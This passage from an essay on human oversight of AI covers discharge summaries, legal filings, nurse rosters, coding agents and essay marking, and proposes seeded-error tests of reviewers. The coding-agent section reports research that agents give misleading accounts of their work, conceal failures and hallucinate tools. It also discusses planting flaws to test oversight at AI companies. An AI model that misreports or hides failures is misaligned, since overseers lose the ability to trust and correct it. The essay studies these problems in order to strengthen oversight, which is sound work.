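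A doctor who isn't swayed by a wrong suggestion may still face extra work and legal risk if she acts on her own view. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, imagine an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

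They argue that "clinician in the loop" is an idea borrowed from engineering, and that it shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. That recommendation assumes that a doctor can care for patients and also reliably catch the mistakes of a system whose workings she can't see. Bainbridge's plant operator found monitoring hard even when it was his whole job, and the endocrinologist has to do it while treating a patient.

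This is a good argument against relying on the doctor as the last safeguard, but a weaker one for leaving her out of the decision, because she has examined the patient and formed her own view. She lacks a fair way to act on it. A hospital could ask for the same written justification whether she accepts or overrides a flag, or it could send the images to a colleague who has seen neither opinion.

Other medical writers make similar complaints, including Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues in a viewpoint article quoted in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026). A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment* sets conditions much like those of Sterz and colleagues, but adds that a doctor needs time to assess the system's outputs.

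Hospitals could also stop asking radiologists to read every image. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes a tool from the company Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' worklists, while people regularly audit a sample. Hardian Health is a consultancy with Oxipit as a client, so its praise is not independent evidence. The arrangement puts people on the loop, where Price wants them, but an audit can easily miss a rare fault. If one in 1,000 of the X-rays the tool calls normal shows a disease, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. A hospital would need a much larger sample, or a way to trace patients who later turn out to have been ill.

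### Drafting a discharge summary

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for the patient and whoever will care for him next. The summary records what was wrong, what the hospital did and what should happen now. In a hospital that uses AI to draft these summaries, the work might divide as follows.

| Task | Who does it now | How a mistake gets through | What to keep for a person |
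|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient and writing notes | Doctors and nurses | Notes contain shorthand and gaps | All of it |
| Collecting the facts from the record | AI | It can't find what nobody wrote down | Supplying missing facts |
| Writing the draft | AI | It leaves out doubts or misreads shorthand | Stating the diagnosis, how sure it is, and the plan |
| Checking the draft | The discharging doctor | Plausible wording looks right | Comparing the main points with the record |
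| Signing it | The same doctor | She signs at the end of a busy shift | Answering for the plan |
| Explaining it to the patient | A doctor or nurse | The patient nods without understanding | All of it |

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results of a trial that tested doctors' checking of AI drafts in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either discharge papers that staff assembled from standard templates or papers that an AI model drafted and a doctor reviewed. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

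The model added 22 statements that the child's record did not support, and doctors removed 18 of them (82%). It also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and doctors caught only six of those errors (27%). For example, a doctor might write "BS normal" to mean normal breath sounds, and a model might expand it to "bowel sounds normal". Anyone who examined the child would probably be surprised to read about an illness he never had, but "bowel sounds normal" is unremarkable and may even be true.

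The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left in 16 of the 22 wrong expansions. A hospital that counted edits would have concluded that they were reviewing carefully. Yesil therefore recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to see what reviewers leave in.

None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential, so the missed errors mainly indicate a risk. Families also understood the two kinds of paper equally well. The trial took place at one hospital, and several of the 22 errors may have come from the same few drafts, which would make both catch rates less certain than they look.

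Whether a doctor's editing improves an AI draft seems to depend on how good the draft is. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had 17 doctors in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital write documents for six invented patients. Specialists who didn't know how each document was produced rated the unedited AI drafts lowest. Drafts that doctors had edited did better in most respects than documents that doctors wrote alone. But in a South Korean study of emergency notes, described in the urgent-care journal JUCM, edited drafts scored lower for completeness than unedited drafts from the same system (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5). The editors had cut or changed something that the assessors thought belonged there.

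Omissions are a particular problem because there is nothing on the page to correct. In a ten-week trial at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received AI summaries of their patients' stays and gave feedback on 100 of them. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, they found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. The missing material included doubts about the diagnosis and other conditions the doctors were still considering. These doctors knew their patients, but the 25% still excludes any omissions they didn't notice. A colleague covering the ward for the weekend would be less likely to notice that a summary had left out doubts about a diagnosis.

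The Stanford doctors also overestimated how much time they saved. Nearly a third estimated more than 15 minutes a summary, but the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. In Kyoto, doctors who edited AI drafts spent about a minute less on discharge summaries and nearly a minute more on referrals, and neither difference was significant. The Stanford doctors did report less exhaustion, which is a good reason to offer the tool. But if a hospital gave them more patients because of the supposed savings, they would lose time they need for checking.

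Surveys of doctors' approval of AI summaries don't establish how safe the summaries are. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that doctors who did not know the source would have approved 92% of AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of clinicians' summaries. But in a Dutch hospital, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found that both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI letters, compared with 95.5% of the doctors' letters. The quality of the human letters may have differed between the hospitals. In either study, a doctor who would overlook a wrong abbreviation when signing a letter could also overlook it when rating one.

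Usage figures are just as ambiguous. In *LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption in a Dutch Academic Hospital*, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) report that staff copied AI text in 58.5% of admissions, but identifiable AI content remained in only 29.1% of the final letters. The staff may have rewritten the drafts thoroughly or found them of little use.

The emergency trial suggests dividing the checking between software and the doctor. Software could compare each abbreviation with the hospital's agreed list and leave it unexpanded if it has more than one meaning. The doctor could then spend her few minutes on what the record can't settle, such as how sure she is of the diagnosis and what should bring the child back. If she writes down these two points before opening the draft, she can compare it with them and more easily notice if it leaves out a doubt.

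### Planning nurses' shifts

Some hospital staff have said how much of a task they would like AI to do. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype with 12 ward managers and assistant managers who plan shifts and four nurses who work them. The system forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and suggests changes to a draft roster, such as giving one nurse a day off when a shift is overstaffed. The planner accepts or declines each change.

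Participants wanted the AI's help with rosters, which one of them estimated take a day or more to make by hand. But they described its advice as a starting point. One would rather build a basic structure and then adjust it than receive a finished plan, and wanted a person to look at the roster again because colleagues have "a lot of wishes". A planner may know facts the system lacks, such as that two nurses share a car or that one is caring for her father, and is more likely to use them while the roster is still being drafted.

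The study also recorded where participants looked. When each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", the typical share of attention on the roster fell from 71% to 64%, and the share on the advice rose. Participants accepted about the same number of suggestions either way, roughly four and a half out of six. Rollwagen and colleagues think participants relied on the reasons instead of checking the roster. That is plausible, but they didn't score whether participants accepted the right suggestions, so the lost attention may have done no harm. A hospital could still place each reason beside the affected shifts, so that staff look at the roster when they read it.

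### From research memorandum to court filing

A research memorandum tells a senior lawyer what the law is on a question, including anything that counts against the client. If the client goes to court, parts of the memorandum may end up in a brief, which argues only one side. Suppose an AI system writes in the memorandum that a 2011 decision "may support" a tenant's claim. The junior lawyer who drafts the brief drops the "may", and the partner who signs it assumes that somebody has read the decision.

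| Task | Who might do it in a firm that uses AI | How a mistake gets through | What to keep for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the facts and framing the question | A lawyer, with the client | The client leaves something out | All of it |
| Finding cases and statutes | AI | It invents a case or misses a stronger one | Searching for cases against the client |
| Writing the memorandum | AI, with a junior lawyer editing | A doubtful point reads like a settled one | Judging how strong each point is |
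| Choosing the arguments | A senior lawyer | She relies on the memorandum's summaries | Reading the cases that matter most |
| Drafting the brief | AI or a junior lawyer | Qualifications disappear | Fitting the argument to the client's facts |
| Checking the citations | A junior lawyer or software | The case exists, so it passes | Judging whether it supports the point |
| Signing and filing | The senior lawyer | She assumes that others have checked | Answering to the court |

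The best-known failure in AI-assisted legal work is a citation to a case that doesn't exist. By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. Many involve people who represented themselves. The database covers only invented material that a court noticed and wrote about, so it can't show how often lawyers file it.

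In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*. One of them, while reviewing a colleague's draft motions, had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The other side could not find the cases. The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, because she doubted that fines were deterring anyone. A rule requiring a second lawyer to review every draft would not have kept the invented citations out, because the reviewer was the one who added them.

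The American Bar Association, the national professional body for US lawyers, set out lawyers' duties when using generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the tool well enough to use it competently, protect clients' confidences and supervise the people who work for them. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, they must review the AI's analysis as well as its citations, and correct misstatements of law, omissions of binding authority and misleading arguments. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent reviewing a draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.

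The High Court of England and Wales took a similar position in June 2025, in its judgment on *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done partly with AI tools. Of its 45 citations, 18 were to nonexistent cases, and some of the real cases didn't contain the quoted words or support the argument. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when somebody else did the research. It also expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure this.

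Software can check that every case cited in a brief exists, but a person has to read a case to judge whether it helps the client. Suppose a tenant stopped paying rent when her heating failed, and her brief cites a real decision in which another tenant did the same and won. The other tenant had first complained to the landlord in writing, but the client had not. Someone who compared the brief with the decision would find the brief's description accurate. Only someone who also knew the client's facts would see that the landlord's lawyer can use the same case against her.

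Reading every cited case closely would be expensive, and many citations support points that nobody disputes. A firm could have software confirm that the cases exist and the quotations match, and have the lawyer who will argue the lawsuit read the few decisions it depends on. She should also look for the strongest precedent against her client before she sees the AI's list, because checking a brief's citations can't reveal a case the brief leaves out.

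### An agent that changes code

Suppose a university wants its essay submission system to stop applying late penalties to students with approved extensions. A programmer gives the job to an AI agent, which reads the existing code, makes a plan, edits 14 files, writes tests, runs them and proposes the finished change. It asks for her permission 30 times along the way.

The agent's one mistake is to switch off the penalty for every student on any course where somebody has an extension. Its tests all pass because they cover only students with extensions.

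| Task | Who does it now | How a mistake gets through | What to keep for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying what should change | The programmer, in a short request | She doesn't say what must stay the same | All of it |
| Planning the change | The agent | The plan sounds right | Approving plans that affect live data |
| Editing the files | The agent | She approves requests without reading them | Setting limits beforehand |
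| Writing the tests | The agent | The tests share its misunderstanding | Choosing the cases to test |
| Running the tests | Software | Passing looks like proof | Nothing |
| Reviewing the finished change | The programmer | She no longer knows the code well | Reading the parts that could do most harm |
| Putting it into use | The programmer or an automatic process | Nobody watches afterwards | Deciding when, and how to undo it |

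Mitchell and colleagues think this kind of work wears overseers down. Almost all of the 30 requests are harmless, so the programmer soon develops approval fatigue. To follow the agent properly, she would have to read its written reasoning, the tools it chooses, the information it passes to them and each change of plan, all of which appear faster than she can take them in. Meanwhile she loses track of the work, and at the end she has to reconstruct why each of 14 files that she did not write has changed.

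The agent's own report may not be reliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did and even conceal failures. Agents also "hallucinate" tools, for example by calling one that doesn't exist or misreporting what a real one returned. An error like this early in a plan can affect every later step.

Experienced developers take shortcuts under these conditions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review and found it hard to fix even simple problems. The university's programmer would miss the penalty mistake by taking either shortcut, because the code exempted students with extensions as planned and passed its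 tests.

These findings describe how developers work but don't measure what share of errors they catch. Programmers who review a colleague's code also rely on its tests and skim the rest, so some of the apparent damage from agents may be how people have always reviewed code. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives firmer support for part of the argument, because developers who learned with AI fell furthest behind at finding errors in code.

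Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop. AI developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next users less careful. Nobody has yet shown this happening across a whole cycle of use and retraining.

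The paper answers three opposing views. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Part of its reply is that the agents keep changing. It cites research by Yin and colleagues in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made them hallucinate tools more often. A programmer who had learned which mistakes last year's agent tended to make might therefore look for the wrong ones in this year's.

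Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better tools and fuller explanations will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reviewer's judgment and need attention that a tired reviewer doesn't have. This is consistent with the finding that nurse planners looked less at the roster when the system gave reasons. Better tools also don't stop employers from expecting one programmer to supervise agents all day.

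The last view is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems learn to reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that some failures would remain because different users want different things from the same system. They are right that a university can't plan on it today. But their reply shows only that something has to guard against mistakes. For many steps, that could be a restriction on the agent instead of a person watching it.

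Several of their own proposals are consistent with this. They suggest deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking, having machines check anything that doesn't need judgement, and letting the agent finish a logical unit of work so that the user can review related changes together. When the user reviews changes in batches, one careless approval covers much more, so they also want a separate check before any step with serious consequences.

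For the submission system, the agent could work freely on a copy that contains no real students' marks, and ask permission only before touching the live system. That would replace most of the 30 requests with one or two that deserve attention. Before the agent starts, the programmer could write down a few cases and the right result for each: a student with an extension, one whose extension has run out, and one without an extension on the same course. The last case would expose the mistake in seconds. This is a programmer's version of judging first, and because a computer makes the comparison, she can't talk herself out of her first answer after reading the agent's summary.

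### Visible errors, fast feedback and who pays

Each profession has an easy error that people have learned to look for and a harder one that passes the same check.

| | Discharge summary | Court filing | Code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to see | An illness the patient never had | A case that doesn't exist | Code that doesn't run |
| Harder to see | A misread abbreviation or a missing doubt | A real case that doesn't fit the facts | Behaviour that nobody tested |
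| When feedback arrives | At the next appointment, or never | Often within weeks, from the opponent or judge | In seconds from tests, or months later from users |
| Who bears the loss | Mainly the patient | The client, and sometimes the lawyer | The software's users and the organisation running it |

An opposing lawyer is a threat but also a help, because he is paid to look for mistakes. The lawyer who signs a filing also risks her own career. These pressures haven't stopped invented citations, but they do bring many to light before the judge decides the case. The opponent is less help when a lawyer misses an argument she should have made, since he has no reason to point it out.

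Programmers get the fastest feedback, so it is reasonable to hand agents more of their work. But tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to check for. The university might not learn about the missing late penalties until a student who submitted on time complained that her late classmates had not been penalized, and by then it would have to correct a term's marks.

People rarely read discharge summaries to look for errors, though patients sometimes find them by accident. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes findings from Healthwatch England, which represents patients, on AI tools that write up medical notes. In one case, a scan had found "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, but the tool recorded that the patient had demyelination.

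A hospital could use this by asking patients or parents to read the summary before they leave and say what looks wrong. They would be good at spotting the wrong ear, the wrong dose or an allergy that nobody mentioned. They could not be expected to know what "BS" stood for. The doctor who wrote it is best placed to explain it, preferably while she still remembers the child.

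## How to write and test a role description

A role description states in writing what a person in an AI-assisted workflow must do and what she needs in order to do it. For example, if a hospital wants doctors to explain their own abbreviations before a child goes home, it has to make this part of somebody's job. Otherwise it will happen only when the right person is on shift.

### A template, and a hiring manager who uses his discretion

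Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting human oversight. They developed it at a research seminar in Germany in 2025 and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the reading of head scans. Users first describe the work, including its risks, the AI system's known weaknesses and the people who use it. They then describe the goals of the oversight and the overseers' skills, authority, tools and reporting lines. Finally, they describe how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. Users can add points or leave out those that don't apply.

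The hiring example concerns the AI system that scores recorded job interviews. In outline, the completed template looks like this.

| Part of the template | Hiring example |
|---|---|
| Task | Judge how well each applicant fits the job, without unfair discrimination |
| AI system | Transcribes the answers and gives a score from 0 to 100, after training on 1,000 earlier applicants |
| Overseers | A hiring manager for each applicant, a technician for the system as a whole, compliance officers for fairness |
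| Monitor | The manager checks sound quality, transcription errors and accents, and the technician looks for shifts in scores between groups |
| Assess risk | Is the transcript too poor for the score to be usable? |
| Decide | Each overseer relies on training, duties and "own discretion" |
| Intervene | The manager ignores the score and assesses the applicant himself, and the technician or a compliance officer can stop the system |

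An organisation that completes the template has to write down that bad sound can lower a score and who can switch the system off. But the example lists limited time and many applicants as a risk without stating how many minutes the manager has for each applicant. He could glance at the audio warning, see nothing unusual, accept a score of 41 and still have followed the description.

Some of these gaps come from how the team filled in the template, which has fields for authority, escalation and limits on resources. But it has no field for what the manager must work out himself before he sees the score. Gaube and colleagues designed it to document oversight, and a description of a reasoning role also needs to cover that work.

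### What people do when the role is unclear

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people an oversight job and let them decide how to do it. They held workshops in groups of three with 12 people who had marked student work, six in computer science and six in psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. The researchers gave them a sample solution and told them that university rules required a person to look for errors.

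Most participants began re-marking every answer. They later described this as inefficient and frustrating, and one said the layout of the answers had brought back old marking habits. On reflection, they preferred to check a selection, such as answers with no points or full points, unusual answers, and those of students the AI might have wrongly failed. Some also discussed choosing whatever was easiest or most fun to check.

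One participant looked for answers that had been given too many points and felt bad about taking points away. Another in the same group looked for students who had been wrongly failed, to help them, and enjoyed the work more. If all of a department's reviewers shared this understandable preference, they would correct harsh marks and leave generous ones alone.

In a second session, the groups designed their ideal screens on paper. They added ways to sort answers, for example by the AI's confidence. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test because they didn't want to slip back into marking. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with an existing model of good work, in which a job is stimulating and manageable, lets people master it, gives them some freedom and connects them with others. From this they drew up a list of 12 points for designers to consider, such as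 whether overseers can see the effect of their corrections.

Leaving out the accept button makes sense for someone who monitors the system across many marks. It would be a mistake for a lecturer who owes each failing student her own judgement, because marking the essay again is her job. A department therefore has to define the role before it designs the screen. The workshops can't show which screen works best, because the groups only drew their designs and the researchers reported how participants felt about the work, not how many wrong marks they found. None of the participants had much experience of AI marking, and they did the task only once.

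The later study followed eight statistics tutors in a real oversight job for three months. It was action research, in which researchers change a working arrangement and study the effects together with the people in it. One researcher sat in on 12 weekly meetings. The tutors completed four questionnaires and took part in workshops after six and 12 weeks.

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. They also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. However, all but one rated the work as only as sociable as before, or less so, even though they had praised the sharing in discussion.

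The tutors also had no agreed standard for what counted as an error. One realised that he had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show tutors where they disagree, but that someone with responsibility for the course has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until someone does, nobody can calculate a catch rate, because two tutors could disagree about whether the same answer contains an error.

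The study included only eight tutors, who had used the new features for about three weeks, so it can't establish how well any single feature works. The tutors' other duties probably grew towards the end of term, which may have affected their ratings.

### Six fields to add

For a reasoning role, an organisation should add six fields to the template: the question the person must answer, the evidence she sees, what she records before the AI's answer appears, the time she has for each case, her power to refuse, and the cases she must escalate.

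The wording of the question determines where the person starts. If the hiring manager has to decide whether a score of 41 is right, he starts from the score, but if he has to decide whether the applicant's answers meet the advertised criteria, he starts from the answers. This field should also list the criteria, so that different managers apply the same ones. The evidence should then include the recording, since the manager can't answer the question from a score and a garbled transcript.

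Before the score appears, he records whether he would invite the applicant and gives a one-sentence reason. The organisation needs this record to tell later whether he formed his own view or adopted the system's, and can use it to apply the two working tests for a reasoning role.

A role description should give the time per case in minutes, so that anyone can multiply it by the number of cases and compare the result with the hours available. If listening to one interview takes 20 minutes and there are 90 applicants, the manager needs 30 hours to listen to them all, not including any time for writing.

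Sterz and colleagues call the power to refuse "causal power". The description should specify what he can refuse, whether he needs permission, and what happens to the case in the meantime. His employer also has to treat a refusal as a proper result. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tests a way of doing social science research with AI under human control. If the person in charge refuses to approve a study because of a design flaw, the paper counts the refusal as a success in containing a failure. A firm that rewards managers only for filling posts quickly treats a refusal as a failure.

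A role description should list the cases that a person must escalate and name who receives them. The junior doctor on nights was free to wake the consultant, but she had strong reasons not to. A rule that she must call about any patient whose pain is far worse than the examination suggests would spare her having to justify the call. For the hiring manager, the rule might be that he must tell the technician about any fault he sees three times in a week.

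### Three hundred essays in 20 hours

Suppose the department accepts that 12 hours were too few for its 300 essays and finds 20, split among four lecturers. That allows four minutes an essay. Each essay is 2,500 words long, so reading one at 240 words a minute takes a little over ten minutes. Reading all 300 takes 52 hours, not counting the time needed to decide on marks and write comments. "Reviews every mark" is therefore false, unless the department only means that someone looks at the numbers.

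If a lecturer needs 15 minutes to read an essay, decide on a mark and give reasons, the department needs 75 hours to mark all 300 properly. With 20 hours, it can mark 80. It could still honestly make either of the two promises below.

**Version one covers a random sample and the borderline cases.** The department could tell students: "Lecturers mark 40 essays chosen at random, plus any others whose draft mark is within one mark of a grade boundary. The AI system marks the rest, and nobody reads those unless a student asks." If there are 40 borderline essays outside the random sample, this takes 20 hours. Each lecturer's description might read as follows.

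| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What mark does this essay deserve under the department's criteria, and why? |
| Evidence | The whole essay, the criteria, and any changes to the question that the student's group received |
| Record before the AI's answer | A mark and two sentences of reasons, which the software saves before it shows the draft |
| Time per case | 15 minutes an essay, for 20 essays |
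| Power to refuse | She can replace any draft mark or hold an essay past Friday without asking anyone |
| Must escalate | Missing pages and suspected misconduct, to the module leader. An unusually large gap between her mark and the system's, to a colleague who has seen neither |

The department should count the borderline cases before it makes the promise. AI marks tend to cluster in the low 60s, so a boundary at 60 could produce many more than 40 borderline cases. If there were 70, they would take 17.5 hours and leave time for a random sample of only ten. Eight second readings would add two hours, which the department would have to find elsewhere.

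This version leaves 220 essays unread, and not all the worst errors will be near a boundary, since an AI system can give weak work an ordinary-looking mark. The department can estimate how common this is only from the random sample. Suppose six of its 40 draft marks are wrong by ten or more. The 95% interval for the whole class runs from about 7% to 29%, so between 15 and 64 of the 220 unread essays could have errors that large. Even if the sample contained no bad marks, there could still be about 19 such errors among the unread essays. The department should decide beforehand how many such errors it would accept before holding back the marks. It should also take legal advice, because a final mark that no person has considered may count as a solely automated decision.

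**In version two, the AI system has a smaller task.** It gives no marks. Students write the 2,500-word essay as practice, and the system checks the references and drafts comments on the essay. The final mark comes from a 600-word supervised piece in which each student defends the essay's main argument against an objection. A lecturer takes two and a half minutes to read each piece and has a minute and a half to mark it, so all 300 take 20 hours.

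A lecturer would now read every piece of work that counts, but no final mark would show whether a student can sustain an argument over 2,500 words. Students would receive most of the comments on their practice essays without a lecturer having read them, and some would be wrong. Ninety seconds is very little time for a difficult decision, so the department might need a second reader for pieces near the pass mark. For a first-year course, this still seems better than version one, because a student who gets bad advice on a practice essay can question it before it affects his mark. In a final-year course meant to teach long arguments, the department would give up too much, and it should try to find the 75 hours.

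### Forty wrong marks

Under version one, the lecturers see the system's draft after recording their own mark, and they could still be drawn towards it, as some participants in the heart-sound experiment were. Neely's commentary on that experiment, *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), proposes that any executive who relies on human oversight should plant known errors, measure how often reviewers catch them, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. Neely adds that an organisation that can't show its reviewers catching errors has no human in the loop. This goes too far, because a lecturer whose approval is required is in the loop however badly she reviews, but the organisation does lack evidence that her approval protects anyone.

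A seeded error is a mistake that someone deliberately places among the AI's outputs to test whether reviewers catch it, and removes before it can do harm. The idea also applies outside marking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes it for companies whose AI agents write code, with a planted security hole as an example.

To test version one, the department could take 80 essays from earlier years that two experienced lecturers had marked independently, with marks no more than five apart. The average of the two marks is the fair mark. Forty essays get a draft mark close to the fair mark, and the other 40 get a draft mark at least 12 marks away from it, with a matching comment. Each of the four lecturers receives ten of each kind in random order and follows the role description exactly. A lecturer catches an error if her final mark is within five of the fair mark. These essays are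 probably easier to mark than most, because the original markers agreed about them, so the lecturers may do better in the test than in their usual marking.

The seeded errors should resemble the system's real ones, such as a draft mark of 63 for a strong essay or an original argument mistaken for a misreading. They should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71, and all the tools together caught 93. Each of the seven they missed was a deletion. People may differ from these tools, but a test without omissions couldn't show whether lecturers notice them.

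Suppose the lecturers catch 22 of the 40 errors, a catch rate of 55%. With so few errors, luck matters. If *r* is the measured rate, *n* the number of seeded errors and *z* = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 22 errors caught out of 40, the interval is roughly 40% to 69%, so the lecturers might miss anywhere from about 31% to 60% of errors. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the interval treats the 40 results as independent and only four people produced them. The test can't rank the four lecturers, because each had only ten errors to find. A lecturer who catches six of ten has an interval of about 31% to 83%.

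The 40 sound drafts matter as much as the wrong ones, because a lecturer who changed every mark might catch most of the errors. If the lecturers wrongly change four of the sound drafts, their false override rate is 10%. Under the review condition, their changes would then improve the marks only if more than about 15% of the system's drafts were wrong.

These figures cover only the 80 essays, out of 300, that lecturers read. If errors are spread evenly, the whole arrangement catches about 15% of them (55% of 27%). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore recommends measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automatic checks and the people. Here, that would mean planting errors in the essays before the software picks out the borderline cases, and counting the errors that never reach a lecturer.

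### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The share of draft marks that lecturers change doesn't show by itself how well the system marks, though a department might prefer this figure because its software can already report it. Even if the department had enough staff to review all 300 essays and they changed only six marks, or 2%, very different situations could have produced that result.

| Situation | Wrong drafts | Errors corrected | Right marks spoiled | Wrong marks released |
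|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, reviewers who approve nearly everything | 60 | 6 | 0 | 54 |
| Fair system, reviewers who change marks at random | 30 | 0 | 6 | 36 |

The override rate is 2% in every row. The department can tell the rows apart only if it knows how many drafts were wrong, as it does in a seeded test. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since it could come from a bad system or from reviewers who distrust a good one.

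### When the catch rate is too low

The department should set its rule before the test, because people who have seen the results may try to explain them away. Suppose it requires lecturers to catch at least 70% of serious errors. With 40 seeded errors, the 95% intervals lead to the following rule.

| Errors caught | What the interval shows | What the department does |
|---|---|---|
| 34 or more | All of it is above 70% | Keeps the role and tests again when the supplier changes the system |
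| 23 to 33 | It includes 70% | Makes no claim about the review, improves the role and tests more |
| 22 or fewer | All of it is below 70% | Stops showing lecturers the drafts, and has them mark without the system until a revised role passes |

The 70% figure is a choice, and a hospital would probably set a higher one for a missed cancer. The department should also choose a limit for false overrides. If the role fails, the department will already have released marks based on a review that didn't work, so it should reread a random sample of those and correct any errors.

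With 22 of the 40 caught, the role fails. The marks that lecturers recorded before seeing the drafts help explain why. Suppose that in 11 of the 18 misses, the lecturer's first mark was fair and she then moved it towards the draft. More training in marking would do little to prevent those 11. The department could make her first mark final unless a colleague who has seen neither mark disagrees with it. If the first marks had stood, the lecturers would have caught 33 of the 40, just short of a clear pass, so the department would have good reason to test the revised role on new essays. In the other seven misses, the first mark was already wrong. Those lecturers may need practice, clearer criteria or more than 15 minutes.

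### The time it takes

The test uses up some of the time that AI was supposed to save, but not all of it. Marking all 300 essays by hand would take 75 hours. Marking under version one takes 20 hours and the yearly test takes another 20, so the department saves 35 hours, or 90 of 150 if the course runs twice a year. But the saving comes from the 220 essays in each round that nobody reads, and the department can hardly call that efficient until it knows how many of their marks are wrong.

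The objection is right for a small course. Marking 80 essays by hand takes 20 hours, as long as the test alone would take, so the department should just mark them all. A smaller test would be too imprecise to distinguish a poor review from an acceptable one. Catching 11 out of 20 is also 55%, but the interval runs from about 34% to 74%. Departments with similar essays could share a test, and the hours spent on it also serve as training if lecturers then see which errors they missed.

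### Reviewers who know they are being tested

Lecturers may well be more careful in a test than in their usual work, especially when half of the drafts are wrong. Neely makes a similar point about the heart-sound experiment, doubting that a junior lawyer who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in a study. A pass is therefore less convincing than a fail. Lecturers who miss nearly half of the errors when they are looking for them are unlikely to catch more when they aren't, but those who catch 36 of 40 in a test may still catch fewer in their usual work.

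The department can find out more by planting a few errors in the real marking. Adding two old essays for each lecturer, under invented candidate numbers, would take two more hours per round and give 40 results after five rounds. Someone other than the lecturers should keep a list of these essays and delete them before release. Bainbridge's objection to making a system fail on purpose applies only weakly here, because each lecturer gets only two planted errors and they are used to measure the review. Staff should still know that the department does this and that it won't use the results to judge individuals, since there would be too few per person to do so.

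The department can also check its results against real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies take random samples of AI-generated work and record what human review each item had, any defects found later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. For the essays, these records would include successful appeals and errors that external examiners found. They can't replace planted errors, because they would miss every wrong mark that nobody questioned. But they can show whether the planted errors resemble the real ones.

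A seeded test is somewhat artificial, like most of the research on oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises this research for relying largely on abstract argument and on controlled studies in which people verify outputs in artificial tasks. A department's own test at least uses its own lecturers, essays and marking system, so its 55% is a better guide to Friday's marks than a catch rate from doctors listening to heart sounds. If the lecturers catch 34 of 40 errors in the announced test but only 15 of the 40 hidden ones, the department should rely on the result for the hidden errors.
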